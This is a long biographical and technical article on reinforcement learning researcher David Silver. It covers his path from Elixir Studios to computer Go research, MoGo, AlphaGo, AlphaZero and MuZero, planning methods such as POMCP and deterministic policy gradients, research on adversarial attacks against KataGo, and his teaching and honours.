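# David Silver: A Career in Reinforcement Learning, from Elixir Studios to DeepMind and Ineffable Intelligence

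## How did Silver get from Cambridge and video games to reinforcement learning?

David Silver (born 1976) is a British computer scientist who led research at the London laboratory DeepMind on reinforcement learning, the training of programs by trial and error. He also led the project behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go on a full-size board. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and now runs the London company Ineffable Intelligence. He is also a professor at University College London.

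### Cambridge and Elixir Studios

Silver entered Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1994 to read computer science and graduated in 1997 with the Addison-Wesley award. According to Shead's 2016 Business Insider profile, *David Silver*, he got the top marks in his class and was friends with a fellow student, Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *David Silver*, he recalled deciding as an undergraduate that recreating something like human intelligence was the one really significant step left for computer science.

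Accounts differ on when Silver learned Go. Shead writes that Hassabis reportedly taught him the game at Cambridge, and Silver said on the podcast that he discovered it at university. But in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, Silver remembered learning Go as a young child and taking it up properly only after moving to London, at a club in a church crypt in Hampstead.

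Hassabis founded the games company Elixir Studios in London in 1998, according to MobyGames' *Elixir Studios*. Shead describes Silver as a co-founder who served as chief technology officer and lead programmer and won several awards for technology and innovation. But the credits of the company's first game, as reproduced in MobyGames' *Republic*, list Silver as one of four senior programmers, Jamie Doornbos as lead programmer, and Simon Green as chief technical officer. Most likely, Silver held those titles earlier and others had taken them over by the time the game shipped.

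That game, "Republic: The Revolution", cast the player as an upstart seeking power in a former Soviet state through politics, business, religion, crime or force. GameSpot's *Q&A* with the Elixir designer Joe McDonagh, from the middle of development, describes an entire city in 3D and a camera that could drop from the stratosphere to an insect in a window box. A team of fifteen was building it. Elixir also hoped to license its graphics and artificial intelligence engines to other studios, but McDonagh admitted that the team was cutting features all the time. After several delays, the game came out in August 2003, smaller than planned, to mixed reviews. "Evil Genius" followed in 2004. Neither game sold well, and in April 2005, after a third big project was cancelled, Elixir announced that it was closing.

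Silver had left by then. No source gives an exact date, but he speaks of five years in the industry and then a year out, and his doctorate began in 2004, which puts his departure at about 2003. The characters he programmed at Elixir followed hand-written rules. Some could beat him, mostly by reacting quickly or exploiting the same pattern repeatedly. On the podcast he dismissed the industry's approach as "short term fixes rather than long term vision". The experience may also have hurt him. *Book Review*, millicosm's review of the Hassabis biography "The Infinity Machine", describes Silver as "still feeling burned by Elixir" when Hassabis was looking for people to start DeepMind.

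### Why Alberta

Silver spent the year out reading, knowing that he wanted to study intelligence but not how. He chose reinforcement learning because of "Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction" by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the field's standard textbook. He wrote to Sutton, who was at the University of Alberta in Canada, and asked him to supervise a thesis on computer Go. Silver told Communications of the ACM that he thought Alberta had the best games research group in the world as well as the best reinforcement learning group, and that he planned to combine the two.

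The result was Silver's 2009 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go*. Sutton and Martin Müller, a specialist in computer Go, are usually described as his supervisors. The thesis's front pages do not label anyone a supervisor, but the two come first on the examining committee, and Silver thanks them first, Sutton for inspiration and Müller for Go expertise and advice. Silver's own account of approaching Sutton is also consistent with the usual description. The committee also included Jonathan Schaeffer, known for the checkers champion program Chinook, and Csaba Szepesvári, co-inventor of a search method that became very important to the thesis.

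### Learning to judge a position

In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions and receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one. In a board game, the reward can be 0 after every move until the end, then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The program isn't told which moves were good, so it has to use the rewards alone to improve its policy, the rule that gives the probability of choosing each action.

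Most of the methods in Silver's thesis do this with a value function, an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a position. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, this is the chance of winning. A program with a good value function can choose a move by trying each legal one and keeping whichever leads to the highest value, but getting a good value function is the hard part.

One could play many games to the end and average the results for each position. This is accurate in the long run but noisy, since the result also depends on every later move by both sides. Temporal-difference learning, on which Sutton did much of the founding work, does not wait for the end. It corrects each estimate using the next one:

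V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the value of the current position, V(s′) is the value of the next one, r is any reward received in between, and α is the step size, which sets how much of the error is corrected each time. Suppose the program values a position at 0.50 and, one step later, values the new position at 0.70. The game isn't over, so r is 0 and the error is 0.20. With a step size of 0.1, the first value rises by 0.02, to 0.52. If the game then ends at once in a win, the second position has an error of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so its value rises to 0.73. Over many games, these updates carry the final results back to the values of positions near the start.

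### Why Go resisted brute force

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, remove any stones they completely surround, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. Smaller boards, such as 9×9, are popular for quick games and for research.

Chess programs had beaten world-class players by searching through enormous numbers of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a formula based partly on counting pieces. Neither part of this method worked for Go. There are up to 361 legal moves at a turn and more than 10^170 possible positions, so programs could not search deep enough. Nobody had a usable scoring formula either. Captures are rare in strong play, so both sides have about the same number of stones, and the result depends on who will control each area of the board, perhaps a hundred moves later. A single stone can turn a won position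 into a lost one. Silver judged that after thirty years of writing expert knowledge into programs, their positional understanding was at best that of a weak amateur. On the podcast he recalled that around 2000 the strongest program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

Silver's first attempt at the problem was RLGO, a program that learned its own scoring formula for 9×9 Go. It looked for about a million local patterns, covering every arrangement of black, white and empty points in rectangles from 1×1 up to 3×3, at every place on the board. Each pattern had a weight. To estimate its chance of winning, the program added up the weights of the patterns present and converted the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It adjusted the weights by temporal-difference learning as it played games against itself. Silver gave it no knowledge of Go apart from the grid, and it learned to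 beat him.

A single set of weights is a crude summary of so many positions. Silver's central proposal in the thesis was therefore to keep learning during the game. Before each move, the program spent a few seconds playing itself from the current position and adjusted the weights to suit it. In the journal version, Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012) report that this "temporal-difference search" beat a plain version of the rival method, Monte Carlo tree search, when both ran the same number of simulated games. When combined with conventional look-ahead, the retuning added 800 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. RLGO reached roughly 2150 on the server where Go programs competed, against 1800 for GnuGo, a good traditional program. By then, the best programs using Monte Carlo tree search were above 2500.

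### MoGo before Silver

Rémi Coulom had introduced Monte Carlo tree search only a couple of years earlier, in the 2006 program Crazy Stone. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, including Silver, later credited Monte Carlo methods with transforming computer Go. The program plays thousands of quick simulated games from the current position to the end, so it needs no scoring formula. It keeps a tree of positions it has met, with a record of wins for each move. While a simulated game is inside the tree, the program picks moves according to their records. Once the game leaves the tree, the program finishes it using a fast, partly random rule called the playout policy. It then adds a new position to the tree and updates the records along the path the game took through it.

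To decide which move to try next, a variant named UCT, by Levente Kocsis and Szepesvári, takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the share of simulations won after playing move a in position s, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, and the constant c sets its size. Promising moves get most of the simulations, but the program never permanently rules out a move.

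Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang at the University of Paris-Sud brought UCT to Go in their program MoGo, with research contributions from Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. They also replaced random playouts with a few simple rules. After an opponent's move, MoGo saved its own stones from immediate capture if it could. Otherwise it looked for a familiar local shape to play nearby, then for a capture, and played at random if it found neither. MoGo was already the world's strongest 9×9 program, and had won online tournaments on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards, before Silver's collaboration with Gelly contributed to it.

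### Shared statistics and learned starting values

UCT treats every position separately, so it starts with no information about a new one and needs many simulations to estimate its value reliably. Gelly and Silver (2007) addressed this weakness in two ways in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*.

The first is rapid action value estimation, or RAVE. In Go, a move is often worth about the same whether a player makes it now or ten moves later. RAVE therefore credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the same player made it at any later point, an idea that goes back to Bernd Brügmann's 1993 program Gobble. In an example from the thesis, Black is considering the point c3. Only one simulation tried c3 immediately, and it ended in a loss, so the ordinary record is 0 out of 1. But Black played c3 at some point in five simulations and won three of them, so the RAVE record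 is 3 out of 5, which is a much more useful first guess.

It can also be badly wrong, because in a tactical fight the timing of a move is everything. MoGo therefore blended the two records and gave RAVE a weight of

β = √( k / (3N + k) )

where N is the number of simulations through the position. With k at 1,000, RAVE counts for everything at the start, for half after 1,000 simulations and for about 18% after 10,000. The ordinary record, slow but sound, wins out in the end.

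The second addition gave new positions a starting value instead of a blank record. This value could come from the value function learned by RLGO, Silver's earlier program. The best setting gave RLGO's estimate the weight of about 50 simulations. If RLGO estimated a move's chance of winning at 60%, the move began with the equivalent of 30 wins in 50, and one lost simulation would lower the estimate only to 59%.

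Gelly and Silver measured each step over thousands of 9×9 games against GnuGo, with 3,000 simulations per move.

| Version of MoGo | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 2% |
| With the Paris group's playout rules | 24% |
| With RAVE added | 60% |
| With RLGO's starting values added | 69% |

RAVE brought by far the largest gain, and most of the credit for it belongs to Gelly. In the notes to the relevant chapter, Silver writes that Gelly devised and built the original version, while Silver worked out the theory and a better formula for the blend, which added about 70 Elo points on the 9×9 board and considerably more on the full one. Silver came up with the idea of starting values and developed it with Gelly. It is less clear how much it mattered that the values were learned. Gelly and Silver found that RLGO's values did better than the hand-written alternatives,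 but their results for longer searches include a figure of 69% at 3,000 simulations for a version with hand-written starting values. The tournament versions of MoGo never used RLGO.

Gelly and Silver also tried RLGO as the playout policy, with unexpected results. Playing on its own with little randomness, RLGO beat MoGo's simple rules in more than 90% of games. But when used for playouts within the search, it was hardly better than random play, winning 9% of games against a weaker setting of GnuGo, compared with 49% for the simple rules. It was also far slower. Gelly and Silver suggested that RLGO did badly because a strong player can still be biased, so that its simulated games lean towards unlikely results. Silver devoted a later chapter of his thesis to training playout policies for balance rather than strength, which gained more than 200 Elo points over the usual training methods on 5×5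 and 6×6 boards.

With more computing time per move, MoGo's score against GnuGo rose to 92%. The 2007 release, which used RAVE and hand-written starting values, was the first program to reach dan strength (the master grades, above the beginner kyu grades) on the 9×9 board and the first to beat a professional on that board in an even game. The title of Gelly and Silver (2008), *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go*, refers to these results. MoGo also won the 2007 gold medal for the full-size game at the Computer Go Olympiad, a contest between programs.

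Against people on the full board, however, MoGo ranked at about 2 kyu, just below the master grades, when Silver completed his doctorate in 2009. A version that Teytaud's team built without Silver had beaten a top-ranked professional while running on 800 processors, but only with a head start of seven stones. Programs of this type then stalled at strong amateur level, and no program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap until AlphaGo.

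## What did Silver's programs at DeepMind achieve, and how did they work?

Shead writes that Silver consulted for DeepMind from its inception and went full-time in 2013, the year before Google bought it for £400 million. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, calls him one of the first employees when the company was established in 2010. Kahn is probably counting the consulting years, since most accounts have Silver consulting from 2010 and joining the staff in 2013.

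The first major result was DQN (deep Q-network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in Nature in 2015. DQN learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels and the score. It used a neural network, a many-layered formula with many adjustable weights, to estimate how much future reward each joystick action would bring. Like RLGO, it corrected its estimates by temporal-difference learning, but it learned which patterns to look for without having them specified in advance. According to the Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS*, Silver co-led the project.

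Silver's best-known work is a series of programs that needed less and less human help.

| Program | Human games | Rules built in | Played |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes, then self-play | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017–2018) | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019–2020) | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

### AlphaGo

Silver told Communications of the ACM that he was keen to return to Go when he arrived at DeepMind, because neural networks might judge positions where earlier methods had failed. He thought the project would deserve a major effort if a network could reach amateur dan level just by looking at the board and picking a move. Without look-ahead, an early network that he built with Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and Ilya Sutskever won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

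*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's training. The team first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move, on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network correctly predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best system from other groups.

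To train the network to win rather than just predict human moves, the team then had a copy of it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games and, still without looking ahead, beat Pachi in 85%.

Finally, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized the results and did much worse on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

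During play, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested moves to explore, and the value network evaluated the positions they led to. AlphaGo also finished each simulated game with a fast playout policy, as MoGo had done, and gave the playout result and the value network's estimate equal weight. The version that used both won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

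The policy network improved by self-play was the stronger player, but the one trained only on human games guided the search better, much as a weaker player had worked better within MoGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### How the search chooses a move

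In each simulation, AlphaGo and its successors repeatedly pick the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move, given here as a chance of winning. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from the position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

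The second term is the bonus for rarely tried moves, as in UCT, but multiplied by P. The bonus is almost zero unless the policy network gives the move a high probability, so the program doesn't waste simulations on most of the board.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations from a position, so √N is 10. Move A has Q = 0.52, P = 0.40 and n = 39. Move B has Q = 0.48, P = 0.30 and n = 9.

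- Move A: 0.52 + 0.40 × 10/40 = 0.62
- Move B: 0.48 + 0.30 × 10/10 = 0.78

The program searches B next, even though A has the better average, because it has tried B far less often. If B's average stays at 0.48 and no other move overtakes the two, B gets 12 simulations in a row before A's total is higher again. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

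AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. In October 2015, a larger version using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap. Experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

In March 2016, an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. This version had larger networks, and its value network had learned from games played by the full program, including its search. Kahn writes that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved a key to the win. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own account, quotes Lee's reaction: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

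For Silver, the match was "the culmination of 12 years of research". According to the University of Alberta's *DeepMind is ready and set to go*, the head of his department at the university had advised him to drop computer Go because it was too difficult.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It also dropped playouts and hand-designed descriptions of the board, and combined the policy network and the value network into one (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

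With no human moves to imitate, the network learned from its own search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the cycle. For each position, the network gives move probabilities p and a value v. The program then runs 1,600 simulations and calculates new probabilities π from the number of times it tried each move. These are usually much better than p, since looking ahead reveals problems that a first glance misses. The program plays according to π until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

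(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent memorization. Its c is a different constant from the one in the search rule. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

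After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's specialized chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and Hassabis attributed the improvement to freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". In an experiment that supports this explanation, the team trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of its own self-play training.

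But most of the improvement since the Lee match came before the team stopped using human games. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the playouts and hand-designed features. On the team's Elo scale, the version that beat Lee was at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, so Master accounts for more than three quarters of the gain. Network design clearly mattered a lot. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero proved that human games were unnecessary in Go, but the evidence that they were holding the program back is weaker.

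Search also remained essential. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network was at 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero: one method for three games

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). This meant removing features that worked only for Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned every training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each and supplied the rules.

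AlphaZero's main opponents were Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, though this was not the version that had trained for 40 days.

These matches were a better test than the ones in the team's first report. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported only 100 games against Stockfish, with a fixed minute per move. In the later match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. The hardware remained hard to compare, because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero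 also used four of Google's chips.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its practice games. During play it examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. The 2017 report's explanation for how it could win with so few is that AlphaZero averages many evaluations, whose errors tend to cancel out. A conventional chess program instead assumes that each side will choose its best move, so one badly overrated position can decide the whole search.

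In chess, AlphaZero often gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. Silver told Communications of the ACM that this could be "quite shocking to chess players".

### MuZero: no built-in rules

To look ahead, AlphaZero had to know exactly what the board would look like after each possible move. The rules of Go provide this, but most practical problems have no such rules. Silver said this was why he turned to problems with unknown rules instead of another game.

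MuZero learns a model to plan with. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide it into three functions:

- The first turns recent observations, such as the board or the Atari screen, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
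- The third takes a hidden state and predicts the policy and the value.

MuZero can then run a tree search much like AlphaZero's entirely on hidden states. In training, it follows the actions from a stretch of recorded play for five steps and compares its predictions with the rewards received, the later results and the probabilities from its searches. Because MuZero doesn't have to predict what the screen or board will look like, the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards or good decisions, such as background decoration in a game.

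MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. Its learned model still worked well when searches lasted 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in training. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games.

Search helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go. Its Atari performance hardly improved with more search, levelling off at around 100 simulations, and it played well even using only its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the learned model might be less accurate for Atari. In this version of MuZero, the team also assumed that an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Silver co-led the project, according to the Lex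 Fridman Podcast.

### Delusions and the attacks on KataGo

AlphaGo had what Silver called "delusions", lasting misjudgments of certain positions that led it to make mistakes. He told Communications of the ACM that his team collected 100 such positions and tried many remedies. Relying more fully on reinforcement learning eventually solved the problem. The fully trained AlphaZero judged all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team started again from new random weights, the program corrected the same errors in roughly the same order. Silver concluded that "we really need to trust it", meaning the process by which a program corrects itself.

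Later research shows that this process can leave large errors in place. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

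The opponent is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo mainly by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. More search helps KataGo, but the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. AlphaZero's own design is also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica did not search and in 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

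These results are compatible with Silver's account of the 100 positions. His team already knew about those errors, which were probably of a kind that comes up in ordinary strong play. Self-play corrects a mistake only if it makes the program lose games, and a program playing against itself may almost never reach the odd positions that these attacks create. In theory, an ideal form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's extensive training had not produced one.

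Researchers have since tried several defences. Wu began adding positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training in December 2022, in about 0.1% of its practice games. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project website, the retrained KataGo beat the original attacker but lost to an updated one. A December 2023 version was also vulnerable to a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. This attack won 91% of games, according to the site.

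Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. None of them stopped an attacker that could adapt. After the repeated rounds of training, a new variant of the ring attack still won 90% of games. However, *Beyond the Board*, a research summary by the organization FAR.AI, reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more computation to find than attacks on the undefended program.

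### AlphaStar, AlphaProof and learned learning rules

Silver also co-led AlphaStar, which in 2019 became the first program to reach grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players see only part of the map. AlphaStar again started from human data, imitating recorded games before improving through self-play.

AlphaProof applied reinforcement learning to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so it can learn which proofs are correct without a human judge. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Nature published the method in 2025. Silver worked with the team, according to Kahn, and is the paper's last author, a position that usually indicates a senior role.

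Silver is also the last author of a second 2025 Nature paper, by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, on a system that developed a learning rule from the experience of many programs in many environments. The rule, which updates a program's policy and predictions, outperformed the best hand-designed rules on Atari games.

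## What university posts and honours has Silver held?

Silver has held university posts alongside much of his work at DeepMind. After his doctorate in 2009, he did postdoctoral research at the University of Alberta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The wiki lists him at University College London (UCL) from 2010, but *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) still gives MIT as his address, so he probably moved during that year.

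In 2011 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gave Silver a University Research Fellowship, a grant that funds early-career scientists to do independent research at a university. He became a lecturer at UCL and continued his research there after joining DeepMind full-time in 2013. Business Insider lists him as a research fellow at UCL "alongside his duties at Google DeepMind". In 2021 he was elected a Fellow of the Royal Society, a lifelong honour separate from the 2011 grant.

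UCL had made him a professor by April 2020, but it is unclear exactly when. Biographies updated in August 2026 still describe him as a professor there. His Royal Society profile does too, but it is weak evidence because it also lists the DeepMind job he left in January.

### The 2015 lectures

Silver's ten-lecture UCL course on reinforcement learning went online in May 2015. The first lecture, *RL Course by David Silver* (2015), has more than 1.5 million views on YouTube.

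According to a student's notes, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, the first half of the course covers the basic theory, starting with Markov decision processes. These are the field's standard description of a problem, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. Silver then shows how to calculate the best policy when the rules are known, and how a program can estimate values from experience and use them to improve its policy when they aren't.

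The second half deals with problems too large to store a separate value for every situation. It covers approximate value functions, methods that adjust a policy directly, planning with a learned model, and the choice between trying new actions and repeating good ones. The last lecture is about classic games.

Other teachers soon borrowed the material. In August 2015, Razvan Pascanu of DeepMind based his summer-school slides, *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, on Silver's notes. At Stanford, Emma Brunskill used Silver's slides in the opening lecture of *CS234* in 2018 and was still using them in 2020. Alkistis Pourtsidou drew heavily on the course for *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Queen Mary, University of London.

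### POMCP: planning with hidden information

MoGo's tree search relied on the whole board being visible. In many problems, part of the situation is hidden, so a program has only its history of actions and the observations that followed each one. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

In principle, the program can use its history to calculate the probability of every possible situation. But the game Battleship on a 10×10 grid has about 10^18 possible situations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead. Silver and Joel Veness avoided both calculations by sampling. Their method, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), works as follows:

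1. The program keeps a collection of guesses about the true situation. In Battleship, each guess is a complete arrangement of the enemy ships.
2. For each simulation, it picks a guess at random and plays on as if that guess were correct.
3. It records the results in a tree of histories and uses them to choose actions in later simulations.
4. After a real action, it tries the same action on its guesses and keeps those that produce what it actually observed.

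To choose actions within the tree, POMCP uses the same UCT formula as MoGo, with histories in place of positions.

Suppose the program has 1,000 guesses about where the ships are in Battleship, and 200 of them put a ship on a certain square. It estimates a 20% chance of a hit there. If it fires at that square and hits, it discards the other 800 guesses and refills the collection by repeatedly drawing from the 200. After many moves, the remaining guesses can become too similar or all be wrong. Silver and Veness therefore added altered copies of the guesses, for example with two ships of different sizes swapped.

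They proved that the program's estimates approach the best achievable values as the number of simulations grows, provided its probabilities for the hidden situation are right. They then tested POMCP on three problems.

The first, Rocksample, is a standard test in which a robot explores a grid and must work out which rocks are valuable. On a version with about 248,000 situations, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second per move. SARSOP, a leading conventional planner, scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of advance calculation, and POMCP matched that score with four seconds per move. On a version with 7.4 million situations, which the conventional planners could not handle, POMCP scored 15.3, compared with 7.6 for simulations without a tree.

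The second was a version of Pac-Man in which the player can sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts, plus any ghost in a direct line of sight. The game has about 10^56 possible situations. POMCP averaged 260 points without any hints about good play, twice the score of simulations without a search tree.

In Battleship, Silver and Veness found that POMCP sank all the ships more than 25 moves sooner, on average, than the common human strategy of firing at random while avoiding impossible squares. But simulations based on the same kind of guesses did almost as well without the search tree.

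POMCP still needs a simulator that behaves like the real problem. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) applies a similar idea when the environment's rules are unknown. Its program plans by running simulations under different guesses about those rules.

### The deterministic policy gradient

Programs such as DQN choose an action by comparing the estimated values of all available actions. This is easy with a joystick, but a robot's motors can take any setting within a range. Limiting each motor to a few settings does not help much, because 20 motors with three settings each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

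The usual solution was a policy that picks actions at random around a preferred one, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. This can require a great many samples when an action has many parts. Training also gets harder as the program improves, because the policy becomes less random, which makes the estimates noisier.

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, instead used a policy that always gives the same action in the same situation. A second function, Q(s,a), estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s. The program doesn't search for the action with the highest Q. It works out which small change to its current action would raise Q, and adjusts the policy's weights, θ, to make that change:

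∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μθ(s) · ∇a Q(s,a) ], where a = μθ(s)

J is the expected total reward, and μθ(s) is the policy's action. The first factor in the brackets is how that action changes with the weights, and the second is how Q changes with the action. E is the average over the situations the program encounters.

A policy with one weight, θ, might set a motor to θ times the distance from a target. If θ is 1.5 and the distance is 2, the setting is 3. The setting rises by 2 for each unit added to θ. If Q rises by 0.4 for each unit added to the setting, the gradient is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 1.58 and the setting to 3.16.

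Changing the policy also changes which situations the program meets, but Silver and colleagues proved that the formula needs no extra term for that effect. Researchers had previously thought that this gradient either didn't exist or required a model of the environment. The team also proved that the usual gradient approaches the new one as the randomness in the policy shrinks to zero.

A policy that never varies would not discover better actions, so during training the program adds random noise to its actions while learning about the noise-free policy. Silver and colleagues found that their method outperformed the usual one by several orders of magnitude in an artificial test where each action had 50 parts, but only slightly on three simple control problems.

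They also trained a simulated octopus arm with 20 controls to hit a target, and it learned to do so in all ten runs. Earlier researchers had simplified this task by using fewer arm segments or a few preset muscle patterns. The team did not test other methods on the full arm, so the result does not show that those methods would have failed.

Roland Hafner and Martin Riedmiller had already used a similar update, following the slope of Q, with neural networks in 2011. The main advance of the 2014 paper, which Riedmiller co-wrote, was the theory. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, including Silver, then combined the method with techniques from DQN in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which made it practical to train larger neural networks for simulated robots.

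### Prizes and fellowships

Silver's first major prize came from the Mensa Foundation, the charitable arm of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. *Mensa Honors DeepMind's David Silver for AlphaGo Program* (2017) announced him as the first winner of the foundation's $10,000 prize for discoveries about intelligence and creativity. The chair of the prize committee said the work on AlphaGo allowed a deeper understanding of human intelligence.

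Silver's largest award was the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives to early- and mid-career researchers. Infosys (2020), whose endowment funds the $250,000 prize, announced on April 1, 2020 that Silver had won it for a breakthrough in computer game-playing. The announcement mistakenly credits AlphaGo Zero, rather than AlphaZero, with mastering chess and shogi as well as Go. The prize is also meant to recognize research with broad implications. In his winner's interview, Silver told Communications of the ACM that other groups had used AlphaZero to plan chemical syntheses and to work on a problem in quantum computing.

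The Royal Society elected Silver a Fellow in 2021 for his contributions to DQN and AlphaGo. Amii, Alberta's machine intelligence institute, describes the election more broadly, as recognition of his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton, his doctoral supervisor, became a Fellow the same year.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made Silver a fellow in 2022. Its fellowships recognize significant contributions sustained over many years, usually at least ten, according to the University of Alberta's *Csaba Szepesvári elected as a Fellow*.

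Silver's Royal Society profile also lists the Marvin Minsky Medal, given by the organizers of a leading AI conference. Silicon Republic reports that the first medal went to the whole AlphaGo team. The head of the awards committee praised AlphaGo for combining classic AI techniques with modern machine learning.

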